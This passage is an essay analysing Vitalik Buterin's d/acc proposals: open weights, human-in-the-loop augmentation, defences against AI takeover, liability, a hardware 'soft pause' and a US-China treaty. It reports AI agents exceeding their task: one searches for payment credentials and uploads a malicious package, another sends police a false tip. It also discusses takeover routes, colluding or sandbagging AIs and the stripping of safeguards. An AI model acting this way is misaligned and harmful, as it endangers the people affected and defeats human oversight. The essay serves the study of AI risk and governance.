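A ban after the first disaster would also come too late for the models already in circulation. Governments could stop companies from publishing new models, but they couldn't delete every existing copy, and enforcing the ban would require them to find out what people run on their own computers. If Alexander's forecast is right, the government would be the protector who gains power from the attack in Buterin's warning about decentralization without defence.

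### Chinese models and American customers

American businesses increasingly build on Chinese open models. Most American AI start-ups seem to use Chinese weights somewhere in their products, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia. They could keep running their current models whatever happened in China, but they depend on Chinese companies for better ones.

Competition among open models is also weaker than the word "open" suggests. According to figures Sequoia cites, the share of new open-model adaptations based on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026. Prysm had about the same share when Ethereum's community began to worry, but no comparable community is trying to reduce Qwen's. This dominance is less harmful than a closed monopoly, because Alibaba can't switch off the copies. But a hidden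 loyalty in Qwen could reach a large part of the world's adapted models at once.

It is unclear who pays for these free models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi suspects that Chinese industrial policy helps fund them, though he warns that outsiders probably can't tell how much the state supports the companies. If he is right, one of the main checks on American AI companies depends partly on the Chinese government, which could end it.

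The US government is trying to keep open models while punishing some of their makers. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported in July that the administration seemed to want to preserve open development while taking a hard line on China. Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies that secretly used distillation on an industrial scale.

In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert partly supports Buterin's objection to the label "distillation attackers", because developers of both open and closed models routinely train on other models' answers. Willison was surprised that the open letter Microsoft and others signed in favour of open weights also defended the practice. But Lambert accepts that a few Chinese companies got around other companies' restrictions, for example to collect model reasoning that was meant to stay private. He would call this abuse or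 jailbreaking. Buterin's case against the label is therefore stronger than a defence of the conduct would be.

Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, raises another problem for polytheistic AI. The new model may also pick up the other's faults, so competing models might fail together instead of checking one another. Sequoia notes that Western developers now use Chinese models as teachers, so the copying goes in both directions.

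### What Buterin supports in 2026

Buterin's sympathy for open-weight developers begins with the people who expect AI to be about as important as the Industrial Revolution, at least for now. He thinks they will naturally want all of humanity to share it, and won't want a small group in one country to decide who becomes a first-class or second-class citizen. According to EconoTimes, he argues that public weights can reduce the closed companies' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools. He would combine them with widely spread defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. He stops well short of demanding that everyone publish everything, and he claims only medium confidence in any of these views.

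Open weights give everyone a complete copy of a model. His other idea is to split the weights among several countries so that nobody has a complete copy. This also prevents any single organization from having the model to itself, and it can be used for models that are too dangerous to publish.

Together, the two ideas suggest publishing models below some level of danger and splitting those above it. In 2023 Buterin wondered about a similar division, banning the most advanced research and requiring open source for the rest. It is hard to decide where to draw the line. In July 2026 Anthropic said that it had never called for a ban on open weights and that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, replied that this testing requirement amounts to a ban.

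Iaso has a point. Testers can give a closed model credit for its safeguards and the company's monitoring, but they have to assume that someone will strip the safeguards from an open one, so an open model would fail at a lower level of ability. The difference is real, though, and a test that ignored it would be useless. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from a strict test, which is a good reason to have someone else design it.

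Published model weights would help most against a would-be tyrant before he had taken control. Journalists, courts and foreign governments could run a capable model that he couldn't alter or switch off. If he already controlled the newest models and most of the computing power, their older model would help them much less.

Open weights help against a rogue AI because thousands of people can study how models misbehave, and defenders don't have to depend on the closed companies. But they also let even the most careless person who downloads a model remove its safeguards. With the models of 2026, the likely result is more hacking, which does damage but leaves people able to recover and improve their defences. If a model could copy itself and resist shutdown, one careless user might be enough to let it spread, and no later ban could undo that. Buterin's support for open weights is reasonable for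 the first kind of model and hard to defend for the second. Developers would need to know which kind they have before publishing it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell.

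## Why does d/acc favour tools that strengthen people and defences that spread widely?

Anyone can own a copy of a published model but may still leave most decisions to it. Buterin prefers augmentation, which keeps a person deciding at each step. He also wants defences that anyone can install, so that a criminal, a government or a rogue AI has less to attack.

### Why a person should decide at each step

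In *d/acc*, Buterin asks developers to build "mecha suits for the human mind" instead of new forms of self-sustaining intelligent life. A mecha suit, named after the piloted robots of Japanese comics, makes its wearer far stronger but does nothing until the wearer moves.

An AI agent given only a goal has to choose the steps towards it, and instrumental convergence causes harm through those steps. Nobody was approving each step when Claude Mythos 5 looked for payment credentials and uploaded a malicious package. A person who had to approve them would probably have stopped it at the credentials. Buterin argues that human feedback at each step leaves less of the high-level planning to the AI, which makes it less likely to do something completely at odds with human values. This works even if nobody has solved alignment, because the person only has to judge the next step and doesn't need to know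 the model's ultimate goal. It fails if each step looks harmless alone, or if the person approves steps without reading them.

Augmentation also makes tyranny harder, because a ruler whose AI only assists people still needs clerks and soldiers, who might refuse his orders. This protection weakens if each clerk can do the work of ten, because the ruler then needs only a tenth as many and can choose them for loyalty. But the tools also strengthen people he didn't choose, such as an accountant who can now go through a ministry's books alone.

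### From picture editing to brain implants

Buterin's path begins with AI versions of Photoshop, in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft. He preferred these to the best-known image generators of 2023, which took one instruction and did everything else themselves. He tried an early version of such a program and found it took some getting used to but worked quite well.

The Open Agency Architecture, a proposal from AI safety research, extends this idea to larger jobs. It divides an AI agent's work among separate components for tasks such as interpreting information, making plans and carrying them out, with feedback from a variety of people in between. Suppose a city wants fewer road deaths. One system would study the accident records, and several others would each propose a plan. Residents and councillors would choose one, and another system would carry it out within the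 budget they approved. Because the planning systems can't act and the last system can only carry out the plan people chose, a harmful goal in any of them would have to get past people first.

If the mayor gave all the feedback, the same design would serve only the mayor, so it protects against tyranny only when the people in between are independent of one another. It also protects less against misalignment if every component runs on the same model, because the components would share that model's faults and might hide one another's misbehaviour.

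The next tools on Buterin's path connect people and machines more closely. They include virtual reality, wristbands that read electrical signals from muscles, and brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a computer. He expects these interfaces to cut the delay between human and machine from seconds to milliseconds. After that he imagines improving the brain through biology, and eventually running a person's mind on a computer, known as uploading. He admits that these later stages "get weird". A summary of his 2026 views on the website Erdscribe still includes uploading or merging with AI as long-term possibilities.

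He goes this far because he doesn't think simpler tools would be enough. He expects that, unless a world government could find every small group with a few graphics chips, somebody will eventually build a superintelligence that thinks perhaps a thousand times faster than people. No team of humans using tools with their hands could keep up.

Buterin wants a security-minded open-source movement, rather than closed companies and venture capital funds, to lead the work on brain-computer interfaces. The devices may read and write people's thoughts, some changes to the brain would be irreversible, and powerful people might get the benefits first. In 2025 he conceded that the leading projects were proprietary. He thinks this reduces public trust in them and shifts attention to which team will win.

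### How much do people still decide?

Competition makes it hard to keep a person involved in an AI's work. Suppose an AI needs ten minutes for a job, and a person has to make 20 decisions during it. Each decision takes 15 seconds of reading and typing and 15 seconds of thought, which adds ten minutes. If a brain implant removed the reading and typing, the decisions would add only five minutes.

| | AI alone | AI with a person deciding | The same, with an implant |
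|---|---|---|---|
| AI at its current speed | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| AI 100 times faster | 6 seconds | About 10 minutes | About 5 minutes |

At first, human supervision doubles the time a job takes, which many customers would accept for safety. Once the AI is 100 times faster than the person, supervision makes the job take about 100 times as long, and the implant only halves the delay because the person still has to think. This is why Buterin's path has to go on to changing the brain. It also suggests that augmented people will lose to autonomous agents in any fast, competitive business long before the later stages are ready.

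Evidence since 2025 also supports this. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) cites a trend in which the length of the tasks that AI can do by itself doubled about every seven months. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to translate one of the company's programs into a language for machine-checked proofs. He got 16 proposed fixes from "a couple of short prompts".

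Cherny chose the program, and people could still reject any of the fixes, but Claude did nearly everything in between. One expert's showcase is weak evidence about how most people work. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that verifies software, think the bottleneck is now deciding exactly what a program should do and which assumptions are safe. If they are right, people still make some of the most important decisions, but only at the beginning and end of the job, which is much less involvement than in Buterin's ideal.

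Buterin accepts this in his design for "deep funding", a scheme described in *d/acc* for dividing money among open-source projects. He calls the AIs in it the engine and the humans the steering wheel. Each juror answers a few randomly chosen questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Anyone may submit an AI model that answers all the questions, and the scheme uses the mixture of models that best matches the jurors' answers.

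Sampling lets people supervise far more work than they could read, but it is a poor way to catch rare disasters. If an agent does something terrible in one of 1,000 steps and a person checks 20 at random, the chance of seeing it is 2%. Sampling is acceptable for dividing up grants, where mistakes tend to average out, but it would have been little use against Mythos 5, which needed only one package to get into other people's systems.

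### When the user is the danger

A tight link between brain and computer may be the best way to keep people in charge of a fast AI, but it would also be the best surveillance device anyone has built. It could reveal thoughts people chose not to write down, which the Stasi couldn't learn by opening their letters. Buterin's remedy, open-source code, would let outsiders check what an implant records and sends, but it wouldn't stop a government from demanding the recordings or making a different implant compulsory. It therefore protects people better from a dishonest manufacturer than from a dishonest state. People who fear tyranny would be safest with devices they can take off, even if those are slower.

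Tools that strengthen everyone also strengthen attackers. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (July 2026) reported field research showing that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram had been using chatbots as battle tools. A fighter who asks a chatbot for advice and then decides what to do is using AI the way Buterin recommends, with a human in control. Human control does not protect against people who intend harm, so augmentation needs defences alongside it.

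*Five Things* also reported that Anthropic and the company AE Studio had built an "off switch" for knowledge that can be used for good or harm, such as virology. A developer could then give most users a model without that knowledge. This protects people from bioterrorists, but it lets the developer decide who has access to the knowledge.

Buterin admits that his ideas about defence and about superintelligence felt disconnected in his first essay. In *d/acc* he argues that they often need the same science. For example, cheap, small scanners could help doctors treat blood clots and could also read brain activity. In the podcast *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), the speakers use "sanctuary technology" to mean systems that provide safety and coordination without removing anyone's freedom.

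### How AI might take over, and what would block it

In *d/acc*, Buterin writes that an AI could take over the world by hacking our computers, creating a super-plague, or persuading us to trust it or to distrust one another. He matches each route with a kind of defence. Since supporters of d/acc also fear rulers, each defence should also be judged by whether it would protect people from their own government.

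| Route to takeover | Defence | Would it work against a government? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Software and hardware that people can verify | Largely, unless the government can compel the manufacturer or the owner |
| Engineered disease | Clean air, fast tests, vaccines that any clinic can make | Yes against a germ or a pretext for lockdowns, but tests can become surveillance |
| Manipulation | Shared fact-checking, and an AI that answers to its user | Only while people are free to use them |

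A government also has a fourth route, which is to send the police to arrest a dissident without infecting or deceiving him. These defences work against a tyrant mainly by denying him information and excuses. Secure phones hide who is organizing a protest, and clean air removes a reason to close public squares. Stopping an army of robots requires other protections, such as the shared control over military AI that Davidson and colleagues recommend.

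Biodefence comes closest to passing both tests, because an air filter protects everyone in the room and gives nobody any power over them. Buterin's rough estimates are that better air would cut transmission fourfold, quickly telling people they are infected would cut it threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. A person with measles, about the most contagious airborne disease known, infects around 15 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to about 0.83, and an outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new one.

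That result requires almost everyone to have the defences. Suppose that each measure covers only 60% of the occasions on which people infect one another. Better air then prevents 45% of infections, quick warnings 40% of the rest, and the immune boost 20% of what remains. That leaves 0.55 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 26%, of infections, so the reduction is less than fourfold instead of eighteenfold. This would still stop something like the original strain of Covid, in which each case caused about three others (3 × 0.26 ≈ 0.8 new infections per case). It wouldn't stop measles (15 × 0.26 ≈ 4) or an engineered virus that spread as easily. Wide adoption therefore matters to d/acc for practical as well as political reasons.

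Fast tests raise a privacy problem, since a network that records who is infected also records where people have been. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which thousands of people share readings from pocket air testers. They use zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. This could prevent officials from using the readings to trace protesters, unless the officials had insisted on a simpler system.

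Buterin's favourite existing example of a defence against manipulation is Community Notes, the system on Twitter that attaches readers' corrections to posts. It favours notes that people on different political sides both approve of, so no editor has to decide what is true. He also wants everybody to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and warns them about scams and manipulation. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have an assistant only slightly less capable than the persuader. People will need this help, because chatbots easily out-argued expert humans in 2026. A Taiwanese app already checks messages on the user's phone for rumours and dangerous links.

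A ruler could disable this defence more easily than the others, by banning the app or ordering its maker to change what it warns people about. The AI would also have to be aligned with its user, so the defence depends on solving alignment, the same unsolved problem that makes manipulation by AI a danger.

**Supplies and communications.** In his first essay, Buterin also argued for physical resilience. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of supply chains, so he values anything that helps a town feed and power itself. He also praised Starlink, the satellite network that kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion. Starlink helps defenders, but it also concentrates power, because a single company, SpaceX, can decide who gets a signal.

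### Breaking into networks and proving software safe

Buterin's optimism about defence has been tested most in cybersecurity. In July 2025 he argued that the "endgame" there strongly favours defence, because developers will find bugs before releasing software if everyone has access to good bug-finding AI. He acknowledged that he was more optimistic than most experts, and that an attacker with sole access to such an AI would do a lot of damage in the short term.

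The strongest recent evidence favouring attackers came on 1 December 2026 in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the British institute spent five months building. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, it had no planted way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, all working without human help.

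| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. No security team was watching, a setup error gave the models a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. The result shows what the model can do for someone with the unrestricted version, but not that a customer could break into a real company with the public one.

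The security company Irregular also tests models on real software and hardware. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" class, so some targets still resist attack, but that may not last. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, which implies nearly a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which implies nearly a sixfold increase. Open-weight models follow a few months behind, and users can remove their safeguards.

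Defenders made their own advance in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, which are shared code that other programs build on. Developers usually test libraries by feeding in huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether anything crashes. This can't show that there are no bugs, whereas a proof covers every possible input within its limits. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for a long time.

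The proofs show that the program will finish without crashing or misusing memory, but only within narrow limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux.

Many serious software faults never cause a crash. If a bank's website shows one customer another's account, the software may be running smoothly but breaking a rule that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these faults "logic bugs" and says automated tools rarely detect them because nothing visibly fails. Buterin predicted in 2025 that some flaws would remain because it is hard to state exactly what people want from software, though he thought this difficulty mattered little for simple questions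 such as whether an attacker can take control of a machine.

Zero Energy and the proofs measure different things, so neither cancels out the other. A company network contains hundreds of programs, plus passwords, permissions and employees, and an attacker needs only one way in. Proving that 123 libraries won't crash closes only a few of the ways in. For the next year or two, attackers with a strong model probably have the advantage over most organizations.

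Buterin's argument looks stronger in the longer term, for two reasons. Defenders who fix bugs one by one have to keep ahead of every new model, but a correct proof about a program stays correct however clever the attacker becomes. One proof also protects everyone who uses the library, while an attacker has to pay for each break-in. At $168 each, that isn't much of a deterrent, but a defender could spend the same amount to test the network first, if the developer lets defenders use the unrestricted model.

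That condition brings back the danger of centralized control. Anyone can benefit from the proofs, but they exist because Anthropic chose to pay for them and had a model capable of writing them. A defence that nobody controls rarely makes anyone rich, and Buterin notes that funding tends to miss the obscure software on which everything else depends. He is still developing deep funding, his attempt to solve this problem.

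### Could defences spread in time?

Buterin made his fullest case for defence in reply to *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander helped write. In its darker ending, the leading American company doesn't slow down. By 2030 a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 controls most of the world, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are, even though medicine in the same story cures cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put filters, lamps and virus detectors in people's buildings. These defences wouldn't have to be strong enough to win a war, because an AI that already held a comfortable position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail at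 least partly.

Buterin sets three conditions for this. Local authorities must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. The AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once. It must also not control public information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. He concludes that building up one supposedly friendly AI ahead of all the others is risky, because if it turned out misaligned, nobody would have the means to resist it. He wants to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less.

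Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, asks in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* who would build the defences. In the scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late, so the second-strongest AI is misaligned too. The leading companies would have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business, and the survivors could fund an impressive range of defensive projects while neglecting the ones that mattered. Hardened power grids wouldn't save a country like France either, because it would still have to defeat an enormous army of robots.

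In the same discussion, Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, adds that even a thousand competing companies might not help, because they would train their AIs by similar methods on similar data. Yudkowsky doubts that people prepare for dangers they can see coming. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk users out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He says even Covid didn't lead governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous.

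Davidson defends part of Buterin's case, arguing that physical infrastructure takes years to build, so an AI six months behind the leader might still be in time to obstruct a takeover. He also proposes a way to detect an AI that is deliberately doing poor work. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence against it. Kokotajlo replies that people rarely agree on such evidence. He says outsiders could list good reforms that OpenAI hasn't adopted, but no one concludes from this that OpenAI is evil.

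They also disagree about whether several misaligned AIs would unite against humans. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the study of AI-enabled coups with Davidson, expects them to cooperate and divide the spoils. Davidson thinks one of them might do better by informing on the others, since courts and contracts make human promises more believable than a plotter's. Finnveden answers that people probably wouldn't offer an AI a large enough share, and eventually couldn't tell which AI was telling the truth.

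Kokotajlo's question is much harder to answer for some defences than for others. A personal AI that detects manipulation is useless unless it is loyal, so it can't be ready before somebody solves alignment. Air filters and germ-killing lamps need no AI. Governments could have begun installing them in 2023, and Buterin was already paying for related research. Their slow adoption supports Yudkowsky's pessimism about people, but a disloyal AI assistant can't sabotage them.

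Software proofs fall in between. People can let a misaligned AI write the proof, because a small, simple program checks it and rejects mistakes. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, warns that a superintelligence would exploit bugs in that checker, or our misunderstanding of what the proof guarantees. The second possibility is more worrying, since Tolmach and Klaus have found that even honest proofs depend on people describing the program's purpose correctly. People can reduce the danger by writing the descriptions themselves and using several independent checkers. They would be wise to do this while the AIs writing the proofs are still too weak to deceive them.

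Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, showing year by year who builds each defence. This is a fair test because Buterin argues that the technologies are possible but says little about who would install them in hospitals and power stations before 2030. Kokotajlo had also chosen a hard case. He wrote that he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, though at least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI, which he thought unlikely.

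Kokotajlo and Buterin agree on more than their exchange suggests. Kokotajlo also opposes building a single dominant AI, and he accepts that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right. Buterin would still like superintelligence to arrive in ten years rather than three, and in thirty rather than ten, because each delay leaves more time to install defences.

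## Can AI be slowed without giving anyone the power to rule it?

Air filters, vaccines and proofs about software take years to spread, and superintelligence may arrive first. Buterin took this objection more seriously than any other in January 2025, when his critics expected superintelligence in about six years. By the time of *Contra Scott on SURA*, some people expected it in less than three. On either schedule, speeding up defensive technologies isn't enough unless somebody also slows AI.

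Slowing AI is awkward for d/acc because anyone who could do it everywhere could use the same power for other purposes. In *d/acc*, Buterin asks what regulation he would support in "the least convenient world", where AI is very risky and perhaps five years away. His first answer is to make people pay for the harm AI does. If that proved too weak, he would build a worldwide switch for industrial computing power that nobody could use against a chosen enemy.

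### What was wrong with California's bill

The main American proposal of 2024 was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. It would have required developers to run safety tests before releasing any model that cost more than $100 million to train, or any adapted version whose further training cost more than $10 million. Developers who took too little care would have been liable for the resulting damage.

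Buterin disagreed with the many opponents who called the bill a threat to open source, since even Llama 3, Meta's large open-weight model, probably fell below the thresholds. He objected instead that the bill fitted the AI of 2024 too closely. DeepSeek soon trained a model for $6 million, and newer models such as OpenAI's o1 moved much of the cost from training to the computing a model does while it answers, which a threshold for training costs doesn't count.

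Buterin also expected any such law to exempt the army, so he looked for rules that don't depend on current technology and leave little room for exemptions.

### Who should pay when an AI does harm?

Liability lets people harmed by AI sue those responsible. It doesn't depend on defining a dangerous model, so it doesn't become obsolete as training gets cheaper. But several people usually have a part in the harm an AI causes, and the law has to decide which of them are liable.

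| Who pays | How they might avoid paying | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Choose AI that asks before it acts | Many couldn't pay for a catastrophe |
| Deployers, who sell access to a model | Screen customers and watch for misuse | People who run open weights themselves don't need a deployer |
| Developers | Test more, and perhaps stop publishing weights | They can't foresee everything that strangers will do |
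| Owners of equipment the AI hacks | Secure their systems | They are victims too |

Buterin would place liability on users first, because they decide what the AI is for. Users who have to pay for an AI's mistakes will also prefer AI that keeps them in charge, which is how Buterin wants AI to augment people. Developer liability could make centralized control worse, because a company that must pay for whatever its customers do has good reason to check their identities, record their conversations, block whole countries and keep its model weights secret.

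He grants that some users are poor or anonymous, but answers that the average customer of an AI company is neither, so developers would still have to offer products that customers dared to use. He also accepts that deployers and developers should carry part of the burden, and he describes their share as a "tax" on control. A developer may build something it doesn't control, but if it keeps control, the law can require it to use some of it, perhaps 20%, for public purposes.

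The case for starting with users gets weaker as AI agents choose more of the steps themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that nobody had asked it to send. Anthropic was both user and developer in that case, but an ordinary customer could have given the model the same open-ended task. That customer would not really have decided to mislead the police, and would know much less about the model's faults than the company that trained it.

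Buterin's most original idea is to make owners liable when an AI takes over their equipment in the course of causing a catastrophe. Under this rule, if Claude Mythos 5 had used the systems that installed its malicious package to shut down a hospital, the owners of those systems would have owed the patients money. The rule seems harsh, but it would give companies and their insurers a reason to pay for secure software, which now often depends on someone's generosity. It would also tempt owners to hide break-ins, so courts would need to be more lenient with owners who reported them quickly.

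Liability works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is considering a step with a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. It has about a hundredth of the proper incentive to be careful. Liability also fails if the disaster is extinction, because nobody is left to sue, or a successful coup, because the people responsible would control the courts.

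For these reasons, hardly anyone in the current debate relies on liability alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but says it doesn't create the right incentives. He agrees with Amodei that new regulation should add to existing liability, and that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

### A switch that works on everyone

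The soft pause is for the case where liability isn't enough. It would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. Manufacturers would build a secure component into industrial AI chips but not consumer ones. The industrial chips would keep running only if they received three digital signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.

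A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In Buterin's design, the signatures aren't tied to particular devices, so one that keeps a data centre running in Virginia works equally well in Shenzhen. The signers therefore can't stop a rival's chips while sparing their friends', a property he calls all-or-nothing. They also can't exempt the army, as a law ordering companies to shut down can.

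The signers could still cheat by withholding their signatures from the public and giving them privately to one favoured army. Buterin suggests an optional safeguard, in which each chip would also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that no single operator can alter. This safeguard should be compulsory, because a government that stole all three keys could then restart its own chips only by restarting everyone else's.

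The design also protects privacy much better than most plans for controlling AI, because the signers never learn who owns a chip or what it is computing. Buterin counts the nuisance of going online every week as an advantage, because it would make people resist any attempt to put the component in their laptops.

Buterin says that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. This is optimistic. Covid vaccines took about a year instead of the usual decade, a tenfold gain, and researchers during a soft pause would have to work without most of the world's AI. His stronger argument is that if a runaway AI were already fighting humans, cutting its computing power by a factor of ten to a hundred could decide who won.

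### Accidents and threats

Since all three bodies must sign, a failure at any one of them stops the chips. If each body signs on time in 99% of weeks and their failures are independent, the chance that all 3 × 52 = 156 signatures arrive on time in a year is 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21%, which leaves about a 79% chance of an accidental stop. If each body signs on time in 99.9% of weeks, the chance of a stop is still about 14%. Lowering it to 1% would require each body to miss no more than about one week in 300 years.

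Small changes to the rule help a great deal:

| Rule | Accidental stop within a year, if each body signs in 99% of weeks | The same, at 99.9% | Who can pause AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sign every week | 79% | 14% | Any one body |
| Any two of the three sign every week | 1.5% | 0.02% | Any two bodies |
| All three sign every week, and each signature lasts two weeks | 1.5% | 0.02% | Any one body, up to a week later |

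The last rule seems best, because an accident requires the same body to fail twice in a row. But an extra week could matter a lot if AI were improving itself quickly. The failures also may not be independent, since a war or a large cyberattack could silence all three bodies at once.

Deliberate interference is harder to design against. Buterin leaves open which bodies would sign and who would appoint their leaders. Powerful governments would want to fill these bodies with loyal staff, and might ignore a body they hadn't helped to choose. They can also punish officials they dislike, as the US government did in 2025 when it imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court over cases it objected to. Each body could protect itself by dividing its key among officials in several countries, so that no single police force could compel or prevent a signature.

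Anyone who wanted to run the chips during a pause would have to coerce every body that was refusing to sign, but anyone who wanted to stop them would need only one, and could threaten a stop to extract money or concessions. The threat would become more serious as hospitals and banks came to depend on AI, and that dependence would also make honest signers hesitate to stop the chips when they should. A pause would also hurt defenders more than some attackers, because a bank would lose the data-centre AI that looks for holes in its software while criminals could keep running open-weight models on ordinary computers.

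### Armies and old chips

The signers can't exempt an army, but a government that controlled a chip manufacturer could order its army a batch of chips without the component, or with a secret way around it. Random inspections might find such chips in a commercial data centre, but armies seldom let inspectors in.

An exemption of this kind would give its holder the greatest advantage during the pause itself. Suppose one army secretly holds 2% of the world's computing power in unrestricted chips, and the pause cuts everything else by 99%. The other 98% shrinks to 0.98% of the original total, so the army now has 2 ÷ 2.98, or about two thirds, of the computing power still running. With a 90% cut, it would have 17%. A soft pause with one hidden exemption could therefore help produce the tyranny that Buterin designed it to avoid. This is a reason to prefer the smaller cut unless inspectors can reach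 military sites.

Old chips are another problem, because only new hardware would contain the component and existing chips would go on working without signatures. If the world's computing power doubled every year and nobody retired or modified the old chips, they would still make up a tenth of the total after 3.3 years. A pause could not cut computing power by 90% until then, or by 99% until 6.6 years had passed. If manufacturers began in 2027, a 90% cut would become possible in 2030, which is too late if superintelligence arrives before the end of 2029, as some people expect.

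### What a laptop can do five years later

Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause stopgaps, because he expects that in five years a laptop will do what takes a supercomputer today. The pause has to give people time to put something lasting in place, which for him is mostly defence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four MIRI researchers, cites a historical trend in which the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, better methods would make up for a 90% cut in computing in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. A pause would probably last somewhat longer, because research would slow down with fewer chips for experiments. But the design can support a pause of only about one or two years on its own.

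Scher and colleagues conclude that governments would also have to restrict research into better AI methods. Otherwise, they argue, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. Buterin's scheme doesn't limit research, so it is much less intrusive but can't last.

### A treaty between the United States and China

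Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last decades. Their draft agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it at a monitored site. Those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

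At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would need two years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations. If the required computing fell to a third of the previous year's level each year, after four years the same chips could train an equally capable model in nine days. The treaty therefore needs its limits on research, and its enforcers would have to know who the researchers are. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and propose checking on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

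Nobody would own a superintelligence under this agreement, so it avoids the worst feature of MAGIC, the proposed international monopoly on advanced AI. It also binds governments, including their military projects, because each country promises not to develop superintelligence "by any means". This addresses the exemption problem better than Buterin's proposal does, provided that inspectors can find secret projects.

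The United States and China would run the agreement. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that appoints the director, approves surprise inspections and decides only by consensus. Because each could also veto the technical staff, neither could use the agreement against the other, which partly serves d/acc's aim of avoiding centralized control. The other 190 or so countries would have much less protection, since the two members could agree to restrict them, and countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips.

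The vetoes could also weaken the treaty over time. If training methods improved despite the restrictions, the limits would have to come down, but either government could refuse. In an emergency, the director could act alone to lower them, but only for 30 days.

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is much more dangerous, because a private company will probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and somebody can make it obedient. If it is decades away, the treaty's powers would still be open to abuse and would bring less benefit. Their conditions for ending the halt also include a "globally-monitored AI development project", so the halt might only postpone the objections to MAGIC.

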